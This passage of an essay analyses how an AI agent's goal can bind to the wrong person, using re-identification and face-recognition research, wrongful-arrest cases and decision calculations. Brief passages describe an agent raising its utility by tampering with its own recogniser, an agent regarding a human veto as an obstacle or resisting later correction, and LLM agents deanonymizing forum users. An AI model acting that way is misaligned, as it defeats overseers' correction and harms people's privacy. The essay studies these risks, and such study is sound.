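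Sometimes nobody else can tell the agent which twin is which. It may lose sight of both men for an hour while their wives are at work and the designers are in another country. The agent could ask the men themselves, but James may want the treatment meant for John, and he may know enough about his brother's life to answer personal questions correctly. Until one of them gives a fingerprint, or a reliable record of their movements turns up, the agent has to keep both possibilities open.

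## Acting when the match is uncertain or the person is absent

An agent that cannot tell John Smith from his twin still has to decide what to do. Standard re-ID systems are little help, because they rank somebody first even when the person they are looking for is absent. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, describes police searches that return a fixed number of candidates however low their scores are. If the person in the picture is not in the database, the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100%. Only the human who reviews the list can reject all the candidates, and Grother warns that people find it hard to compare photographs of strangers.

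### What a threshold can do

A threshold lets a system return nobody when no score is high enough. Raising it can reduce false matches but can also cause more missed ones, and sometimes no setting avoids both. Suppose a system searching for John gives him a score of 0.70 in a clear picture and 0.50 in the rain, and gives his brother Peter 0.55. A threshold of 0.60 rejects Peter but misses John in the rain, while 0.45 finds John both times but also accepts Peter. No threshold gets all three pictures right, because Peter's score lies between John's two.

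A threshold also protects people only if the user keeps to it. Grother describes a procedure in which an investigator who gets no results may lower the threshold and search again, this time getting two leads. That is reasonable if somebody then checks the leads. An agent that kept lowering its threshold until it found a match for John, and then acted without a check, would be no safer than one with no threshold.

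### Open-set results

Yao and colleagues found that many people in the gallery went unrecognised at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. QME is an earlier method that combines several recognisers.

| Dataset | System | Rank-1 | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCVID | AdaFace | 94.0 | 13.0 |
| MEVID | CLIP-ReID | 69.9 | 49.7 |
| LTCC | CLIP-ReID | 76.7 | 42.0 |
| LTCC | QME | 80.7 | 60.7 |
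| LTCC | Yao and colleagues' method with QME | 80.5 | 29.1 |

The last two systems have almost the same Rank-1, but one misses twice as many people as the other. Rank-1 is therefore a poor guide to how well a system copes with absent people. (The LTCC scores are higher than those for changed clothes, probably because this test includes people wearing the same clothes.)

The differences are less certain than they look. LTCC has 493 queries, and about a fifth of them come from people treated as absent, so the 1% limit allows roughly one false alarm. The 29.1% figure has a standard deviation of 21 points across the ten draws.

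Face recognition does far better with good photographs. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of the people in the gallery when it gave false alarms in one search in 1,000. NIST's largest gallery holds 12 million people, but the 0.15% figure may come from a smaller one. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest algorithm ranked first in most of NIST's search tests, including the one with 12 million people. In searches of visa and border photographs, the algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry.

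Grother says that a face search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time, apart from exceptions such as twins, if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. When one of these conditions fails, searches can fail often. In a gallery of 1.6 million people, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photographs were ten years old and showed them in their early teens. Other algorithms did much better.

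Poor images also make correct matches hard to trust. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

### What happened when people acted on false matches

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after AI software linked her to a series of bank frauds. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*) for $10 million (ABC News, 2026, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*). Bank records helped clear her, and the police acknowledged errors in their investigation (Lacsina, *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*).

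In a similar case in Kentucky, prosecutors dropped cheque fraud charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. According to the lawsuit, the police department's policy allowed officers to use face recognition only to find leads.

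In both cases, people corrected the mistake with evidence unrelated to appearance. Looking for such evidence before the arrest would have been a much smaller burden than months in jail. An agent caring for John could likewise treat a match as a reason to look for other evidence before doing anything drastic.

False alarms are a particular problem when most of the people a system scans are not on its list. If 1,000 people enter a shop in a day and one of them is on the list, a system that wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about ten innocent people and at most one suspect. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, false matches led staff to confront customers, ban some from shops and search an 11-year-old girl. Regulators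 later barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

### The effect of scale

Enlarging the search has a similar effect. If a recogniser wrongly matches a stranger to John with probability *f*, a search through *N* strangers produces *fN* false candidates on average. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, its face check for unlocking phones. The table applies that rate to searches of different sizes, assuming John is present and passes the threshold. The last column is an average over many searches.

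| People searched | False candidates | Share of candidates who are John |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 0.01% |

A match that is nearly conclusive in a town is thus almost worthless in a search of the whole world.

The best recognisers may make fewer than one false match per million comparisons. If NEC's result did come from a gallery of 12 million, one false alarm in 1,000 searches amounts to about one false match in 12 billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of 8 billion people would produce about 0.7 false candidates on average. That would make a worldwide search useful, but only with good, recent photographs of everybody.

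An average false alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups. In one of Grother's examples, a threshold that nominally gives a false alarm in one search in 500 gives one in 16 for East Asian women. The strangers most likely to be mistaken for John are men of his age and ancestry, so the rate for that group matters more than the overall rate.

### A probability for each possible John

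Hibbard's formula already averages over *z*, the possible accounts of what has happened in the world. But the utility of each account, *u*(*h*, *z*), depends on whose health counts, and the matching algorithm determines that before the averaging. If the algorithm assigns a 60% probability to John being candidate A and 40% to his being candidate B, the formula still gives A's health full weight and B's none.

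Designers could keep the uncertainty by adding a second sum, over the possible bindings *b*:

*u*(*h*) = Σ*b* *P*(*b*) Σ*z* *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u**b*(*h*, *z*)

*P*(*b*) is the probability that *b* is the right binding, and *u*<sub>*b*</sub> is the utility if it is. The agent should revise *P*(*b*) as evidence arrives. Suppose that John is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and that A has a 70% chance of being healthy and B a 40% chance. The utility is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67.

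The agent now gives a little weight to B's health. If one dose of a drug would raise A's chance of health by 0.05 or B's by 0.5, giving it to A adds 0.045 to the utility and giving it to B adds 0.05. The agent therefore treats B, who is probably not John. This choice is defensible as a kind of insurance, but the designers might not expect it.

A specification based on history may not need the second sum. If the goal concerns "the man who posed for these photographs", each account *z* already includes who posed for them. The agent can look up the right man in each account, and Hibbard's original formula then averages over John's identity as well as his condition. The second sum is most useful when the agent could know everything that happened and still not know whom the designers meant. In other cases, the probability of a binding may depend on *z*, and the simple formula would have to allow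 for that.

### When it pays to ask

Suppose candidate A could have a risky operation. It adds 0.2 to the agent's utility if A is John and subtracts 0.9 if he is not. If *p* is the probability that A is John, operating at once is worth

0.2*p* − 0.9(1 − *p*) = 1.1*p* − 0.9

This is positive only if *p* is above about 0.82. The threshold depends on the stakes, so it should differ between actions. For a vitamin that adds 0.02 for John and subtracts 0.001 for anybody else, the threshold is about 0.05.

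At *p* = 0.9, operating at once is worth 0.09. Suppose the agent can first ask somebody who knows which man is John, and asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.01. Asking and then operating on the right man is worth 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, more than twice as much. If the answer only confirms or rules out A, and the agent does nothing when it rules him out, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.17. If the answer always identifies the right man, the agent should ask unless *p* is above about 0.99.

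The agent could also collect more evidence itself. The system in *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* accepts somebody as enrolled only if the probability of the most likely identity is high enough, and it makes this decision more accurately when it can take more samples first. A strategy for picking informative cues did better than random choice with 170 enrolled people, but worse with 22.

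The loss of 0.9 is an assumption that the designers have to build in. If the goal concerns only John's health, harm to a stranger counts for nothing, and operating on the wrong man matters only because it uses up time or medicine that John needs. An agent unsure who John is would then try not to waste its efforts, but it would give no weight to the harm it might do to a stranger. To make it avoid that harm, the designers have to give other people's health some weight too.

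### The case for building in uncertainty

Despite this, uncertainty over bindings is attractive because the agent asks for help in order to pursue its own goal, without needing a separate rule that tells it to ask. Stuart Russell and other researchers have made a similar argument using assistance games, which model a machine that tries to serve a person's goal without knowing exactly what that goal is. Such a machine has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

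The same argument applies to letting someone stop the agent. Suppose the agent proposes to operate on A, and John's wife can veto the operation. If she vetoes it exactly when A is not John, the proposal is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18, compared with 0.09 if she cannot intervene. The agent therefore gains by leaving her free to stop it. An agent certain that A was John would expect no gain from her veto and might regard it as an obstacle.

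This seems a better design than a fixed binding, and it would have helped with several of the earlier problems. An agent that confused John with his twin would have a reason to take a fingerprint, and one that lost him in a crowd would have a reason to keep both candidates in mind. But the benefits depend on the probabilities being about right, John being among the candidates, and the answers coming from the right people.

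### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose a recogniser gives a 99.5% probability that A is John, but is right only 70% of the time when it does so. The agent expects to gain about 0.19 by operating at once, so it doesn't ask, but on average it loses 0.13. Overconfidence here makes the agent act wrongly and also removes its reason to check.

Recognisers usually report similarity scores, and the same score can mean different things in different conditions. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) searched for police photographs of black men in galleries of up to about 13,000 people. They used good pictures to choose a threshold of 0.495. When they shrank the query pictures to 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged them again, at most 1.7% of the people who were in the gallery scored high enough to be accepted. Across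 all their tests, the threshold that balanced wrongly accepting people outside the gallery against wrongly rejecting people in it ranged from 0.296 to 0.519.

Choosing a new threshold for the worst pictures did not fully solve the problem. When the person was in the gallery and a score passed the new threshold, the top candidate was the right person only 66% to 84% of the time. A system in use also could not choose the threshold this way, because it would need to know the right answers beforehand.

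Poor pictures lowered the scores of true matches in these experiments, but they can also raise the scores of false matches. Grother shows that very small face images can produce high scores between different people. So an agent can't correct for a bad camera just by lowering its threshold.

Some methods make scores more informative. Yao and colleagues estimate how highly strangers score against each enrolled person, and judge each new score against that estimate. If strangers often score 0.6 against John, a score of 0.6 is weak evidence for him, even if it would be strong evidence for Peter. In one test, this adjustment reduced the share of people missed from 19.1% to 11.0%. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) checks where the top candidate's other photographs fall in the ranking. Pangelinan and colleagues check whether ten separately trained networks choose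 the same person.

The source of *P*(*b*) also affects the agent's incentives. Suppose A is healthy, B is ill, and a recogniser gives each a probability of 0.5 of being John, so the utility is 0.5. If *P*(*b*) is the recogniser's output, the agent can raise its utility to 0.9 by altering the recogniser to give A a probability of 0.9, without making anybody healthier. An agent whose *P*(*b*) is its own belief, given everything it has done, gains nothing from this, because it knows that it altered the recogniser. Hibbard's answer to the delusion problem works for the same reason.

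### When John is not among the candidates

Probabilities over a list of candidates add up to 1 even if none of them is John. If the agent considers only A and B, evidence against B raises the probability it assigns to A being John, although both may be strangers.

Designers can add the possibility that John is neither A nor B. Suppose the agent gives this a probability of 0.3 and divides the rest between A and B in the same ratio as before. The probability that A is John falls from 0.9 to 0.63, and the value of operating on A at once falls from 0.09 to about −0.21, so the agent should wait or keep looking.

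A search provides evidence about whether the person is absent. Suppose John is equally likely to be in a city of a million people or somewhere else. The recogniser finds him 90% of the time if he is there, and has a false match rate of one in a million. On average, a search produces 0.45 correct matches and one false match, so about 31% of matches are John. If the search returns no matches, the probability that he is somewhere else rises from 50% to about 91%.

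The agent also needs a utility for the case where John is somewhere else. If the designers give that case a fixed value, such as 0, looking for him there cannot raise the agent's utility, and the agent will concentrate on the candidates it already has. If the value depends on how John is doing wherever he is, the agent has a reason to find him, but only if its model can represent a man it has not yet located.

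### Who is answering?

To ask John's wife which man is John, the agent must know who she is. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* accepted a stranger as its owner, and it would presumably have accepted the stranger's answer to such a question too.

Even a small chance that the caller is an impostor can make an answer much less useful. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that A is John, and the caller says that John is B. John's wife would always answer correctly, but there is a 5% chance that the caller is an impostor who wants B to get the operation and would name B either way. The probability that B is John is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. This is below the 82% needed to operate on B, and the probability that A is John is now only 31%, so the agent should operate on neither man until it learns more.

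The agent could ask someone else to confirm who the caller is, but it would then have to identify that person too. This chain of checks can end, because some people are much easier to identify than a man lost in a crowd. For example, John's doctor might answer from a hospital office, on a line that engineers connected before they switched the agent on. The agent would know from the line which office it had reached, but it would still have to trust the hospital about who was sitting there.

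## Whether findings about re-identification systems apply to more general models

Most re-ID systems have only cropped images to compare. An advanced agent looking for John Smith could also listen to his voice, read his letters and medical records, check where his phone is, remember what he did yesterday and watch him continuously. Its mistakes might therefore have little in common with those of most re-ID systems.

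### What richer evidence adds

This is a serious objection, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose a man is equally likely to be any of the million people in a city, one of whom is John. A face match that is 1,000 times as likely for John as for a stranger gives only about a 0.1% probability that the man is John. If his voice also matches (100 times as likely for John) and he is standing where John's phone is (50 times as likely), the probability rises to about 83%.

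Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) show in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that AI agents can often identify people without any pictures. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and had AI agents search the web for each person. The agents correctly named 226 people and wrongly named 25. In nearly all the other cases they gave no answer. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

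A second experiment compares something like re-ID with a more general method. The researchers turned written profiles into embeddings and looked for the nearest match. At a threshold where 99% of accepted matches were correct, this method identified 4.4% of the people. When a language model also reasoned about the leading candidates, the share rose to 45.1%.

These people had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say the profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Their method found only 2.8% of people at the same precision on a harder task, which was to link one person's accounts in different film discussion groups. Still, the results support the objection, since they found about ten times as many people by reasoning over varied evidence as by using similarity alone.

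But richer evidence also creates new ways to fail. Like clothing, each source can change while the person stays the same, as when a voice goes hoarse, someone gets a new phone or a hospital replaces its records system. Each source also gives an impostor something new to fake. If John's brother Peter forges a video call that supplies both the face and the voice, both matches become worthless, and the phone's location alone leaves a probability of about 0.005%. The deceived agent in *Agents of Chaos* had its own e-mail and files, but it relied mainly on a name and a tone of voice.

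Designers would probably also trust a better-informed agent with more decisions. If its error rate falls to a tenth but it makes 100 times as many decisions, it makes ten times as many mistakes. Those mistakes may be more serious than a re-ID system's, because some of the decisions may concern surgery rather than the ranking of pictures.

### A general model as judge

Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026), in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, tested whether a general model could improve on specialist ones. They used a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. Their test was CHIRLA, a dataset of 22 people whom seven office cameras filmed over seven months, in different clothes from one session to the next. They trained nothing on CHIRLA. The system works as follows:

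1. Two specialist re-ID networks, DIFFER and SapiensID, each rank the gallery.
2. If both rank the same person first, the system keeps SapiensID's ranking.
3. If they disagree, the system merges the top eight images from each into a shortlist of up to 16.
4. The general model, Qwen3.6-27B, compares the shortlist with the query and puts it in order.

The table gives Rank-1 for SapiensID (the better specialist), for an average of the two specialists' scores, and for the system with the judge.

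| Test | SapiensID | Averaged scores | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, person reappears | 65.5 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Same session, several cameras | 61.3 | 64.5 | 76.1 |
| Different days | 35.5 | 41.0 | 46.9 |
| Different days, several cameras | 43.4 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| Average | 51.4 | 55.0 | 64.4 |

This is good evidence that general ability helps with recognising individuals, and that specialist systems make fewer errors when combined with a general model. But the general model still relied on the specialist systems to narrow the gallery to a few images first, and Dominguez-Dager and colleagues consider it infeasible for such a model to search a large gallery alone.

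Many of the remaining errors occurred when the right person was on the shortlist. The specialists disagreed on about 60% of queries. In those cases, the shortlist included the right person 90.8% of the time, but the published averages imply that the judge ranked that person first only about 59% of the time. So in nearly a third of the disputed cases, the judge ranked someone else first even though the right person was among the candidates. Raising the shortlist limit from 16 to 40 images did not improve Rank-1.

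When the specialists agreed, they were right only 74.9% of the time. Also consulting the judge on these queries raised average Rank-1 from 64.4% to 65.0%, which is not a significant difference.

Some of the judge's errors came from mixing up the images. In one of the four tests, adding a sentence identifying the query image raised Rank-1 by 4.8 to 8.5 points, while rewording the task made no significant difference. Swapping the order of the two specialists' candidates changed the judge's first choice in 18% to 31% of disputed queries, though average accuracy hardly changed. In another failure, the judge treated long hair as a sign that somebody was a woman and moved the correct images from ranks 2 to 4 down to ranks 9 to 11. The researchers had told it to compare gender, which may have contributed.

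An agent would face a harder task than the "different days" test. The test's galleries contain only 13 people in all, and the system still ranked the wrong person first more than half the time. The closed-set rules also discard queries from people who are not in the gallery or whom the dataset treats as distractors, which an agent could not do. These rules remove about a quarter of the queries in this test, and nearly half when several cameras are also involved.

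### Recognising faces, and refusing to

Tests of faces alone give similar results. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked open models whether two photographs showed the same person. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, compared with 97.3% for a specialist face recogniser. On pairs taken up to 30 years apart, it scored 66.0% and the specialist 98.3%. The newer and larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged only 70.3%, so general improvements in models did not automatically make them better at recognising faces.

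Those models are now dated. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that a Gemini model averaged 90.0% on a different set of faces, but only 80.1% for Asian women.

General models also recognise famous people better than unknown ones. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of four faces matched a given one. They used an image generator for the pictures of both celebrities and invented people, so that differences in picture quality would not affect the comparison. Qwen3VL-8B reached 85.2% on celebrities and 65.7% on invented people. The researchers attribute the gap to the model turning familiar faces into names and comparing the names, which it cannot do for strangers. This fits the web-trained model's good results on celebrities in the 11-model comparison. For John, the relevant figure is 65.7%.

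The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3VL scored 36 points higher on famous faces than on unknown ones, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored about 20 points higher. The models' internal features also contained information missing from their answers. Comparing those features directly gave 74.1% on unknown faces for the larger version. Further training on the matching task improved the answers, so at least part of this weakness looks temporary.

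Models also often decline to identify people, which makes their ability hard to measure. In *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a person from a reference picture appeared in another image. It cited safety rules rather than inability, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. A model in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) declined to name a real person in a photograph, then speculated about which fictional character the costume represented. By contrast, Shahgir and colleagues found that InternVL3.5 could not recognise most celebrities.

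Good tests count refusals separately from failed attempts. *MultiPriv* (2025) counts an answer as a refusal only if the model clearly declines, and treats a wrong answer as an attempt. Lermen and colleagues had an agent look for 33 scientists who had given anonymous interviews. It named nine correctly and two wrongly, and the other 22 cases were reported together as "refusals or abstentions". Some of those 22 may have been refusals to name scientists the agent could have identified, so nine is a minimum for how many it could identify.

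*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that when asked about obscure people, some models answer "unknown", while others always produce a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person.

### How language models represent particular people

One way a goal can lose its person is that the learned model contains nothing that stands for him. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons tied to one person, place or organisation. They gave language models many prompts about the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and scored each neuron by

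*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

Here *z* is how strongly the neuron responds compared with its usual level. A neuron with a mean of 6 scores 18 if its standard deviation is 2, and 72 if it is 0.5. The score is therefore higher for neurons that respond strongly and consistently.

In the model Qwen2.5-7B, reversing and amplifying the activity of one neuron reduced the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama to about 12% of normal, but left recall about Trump almost unchanged. Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron. Of the 200 popular entities in the study, 131 had a neuron that passed this kind of test.

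The researchers also replaced each name with a placeholder and switched on the named entity's neuron. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely next words for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron.

This is encouraging for a binding procedure because it suggests that a learned model can contain a structure for one individual that does not depend on the way his name is written. But the entities were all well known, and the effects were weaker in the other six models. The neuron also gives access to stored facts about Obama, whereas a goal about his health would need a structure that keeps track of him now.

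A model that had never heard of John would have to build its representation of him from what it read or saw while working. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested how well five models group different mentions of one entity and separate entities that share a name. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. An agent reading about two John Smiths might therefore sometimes mix them up.

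### What happens while a person is out of sight

Video world models, which predict or generate what a camera will see, are closer to the kind of learned model that Hibbard had in mind. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of them with 9,600 videos. In a typical test, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed, but the models tended to show it where it had been. One model, Wan, scored 0.66 for showing returning subjects in the correct state, and a version about ten times larger scored 0.62.

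Other tests found related problems. In *MemoBench* (2026), no model scored above 0.6 for making objects reappear properly. *WorldMemBench* (2026) reports that memory gets worse as models repeatedly return to the same place.

These tests mostly measure whether a returning object is in the right state, not whether it is the same individual. In *World Observer*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026) use "impostor" for an object that returns in a plausible but wrong state. The "object identity" measure in *R2M-Bench* (2026) checks that objects are still present with a compatible appearance, so Peter might pass as John if he came back in John's coat. The results are therefore better evidence that models lose track of what John is doing than that they replace him with somebody else.

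Lin (2026) argues in *Persistent Computational State* that models are blamed too much for forgetting. The software that runs them often discards their internal state after each request, on the mistaken assumption that the state can always be recomputed. This may explain some of the forgetting, but not all of it, because existing models also failed when Choi and colleagues tested them on clips short enough to need no retrieval from memory. Their own system did better by continuing to simulate the regions outside the camera's view.

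Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked inside a single model, V-JEPA 2. They hid the part of a video where a ball was moving and checked whether the model's prediction for that part looked more like a world with the ball or one without it. In one version of the model, the prediction looked more like the world with the ball in 92% of scenes at first and in none about 0.3 seconds later. In this test, the predictions of larger and smaller versions stopped resembling the world with the ball about as quickly.

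After only 3,000 more training steps, on artificial scenes, the model went from almost never predicting that a ball was still inside a closed box to always predicting it. However, the retrained model also tended to keep predicting a hidden ball for up to 1.6 seconds when later frames showed that it had gone. An agent with the same tendency might keep believing that John was in his house after seeing the empty rooms.

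### Errors that capability should reduce

A more capable agent should make fewer errors from poor images, mainly because it can look for better evidence. It could wait for John to turn round, speak to him, or work out from his appointments who is likely to be at the clinic. But an image can contain too little information for any agent to identify the person. If a face 14 pixels wide fits John and Peter equally well, even a perfect reasoner has to give each a probability of 50%. Capability then helps only if the agent notices that the image is uninformative and has time to find other evidence, so urgent decisions are likely to remain the hardest.

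New cameras and places should also become less of a problem. CHIRLA's cameras were new to every part of Dominguez-Dager and colleagues' system, and the general model still improved the results in every test. Larger, newer models are not always better at recognition, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B was worse with faces than an older, smaller model, and people may send more capable agents to less familiar places. But the narrowing gap between results for famous and unknown faces, and the gains from further training, suggest that developers can reduce these errors if they want to.

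General models probably lose track of people who go out of sight, much as re-identification systems do. Larger models were not reliably better at keeping track of them, but extra training and better memory helped.

### Errors that capability may leave in place

Suppose a clerk accidentally merges the records of two John Smiths, and an AI agent's designers tell it to keep "the patient in this file" healthy. A capable agent would notice that the file describes two men. But if the designers never thought about either man separately, there may be no fact about which one they meant, in which case even a more intelligent agent couldn't discover it.

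The best answer is that such cases are rare, because the designers usually did mean somebody, and an agent that read their emails or knew whom they had visited that week could probably work out whom. Lermen and colleagues' agents identified people from clues that nobody had meant to be identifying. A more capable agent should therefore be able to resolve many careless descriptions, as long as the binding procedure looks for the person the designers meant rather than the one who best fits their words.

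Sometimes the designers have to state what counts as "the same". *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on shop listings, where two shoes of different colours can be the same design but not the same variant. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 96.8% at interpreting product descriptions but only 71.8% at applying a given matching rule. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also did much worse at applying the rule than at interpreting descriptions. Better models may close this gap, but somebody would still have to choose the rule.

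Exact duplicates pose a different problem, because nothing about the duplicates themselves can tell them apart. This problem hardly arises for people, since no two are exactly alike, not even identical twins. On pairs of images with near-identical subjects in *NearID* (2026), a general model succeeded 49.7% of the time and a specially trained one 99.2%, so the differences were detectable. The problem remains for new phones, copies of a file and perhaps simulations of John, which can be told apart only by their histories. A capable agent might keep better records, but it could not recover a history that left no trace.

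A goal can also attach to the wrong concept, such as what John's wife reports about his health instead of his health itself. Greater capability may not prevent this, since an agent can have a perfect concept of John without its goal attaching to that concept. But capability could help the designers. If better models represent individuals more clearly, researchers might suppress a model's representation of John, then its representation of his wife's reports, and see which changes the agent's plans. Yona and colleagues tried something similar with factual recall, but it worked for only 131 of 200 famous entities in their best case, and recalling a fact about someone is not the same as having a goal about him. The designers would also have to run the test early, because the agent might resist a later correction.
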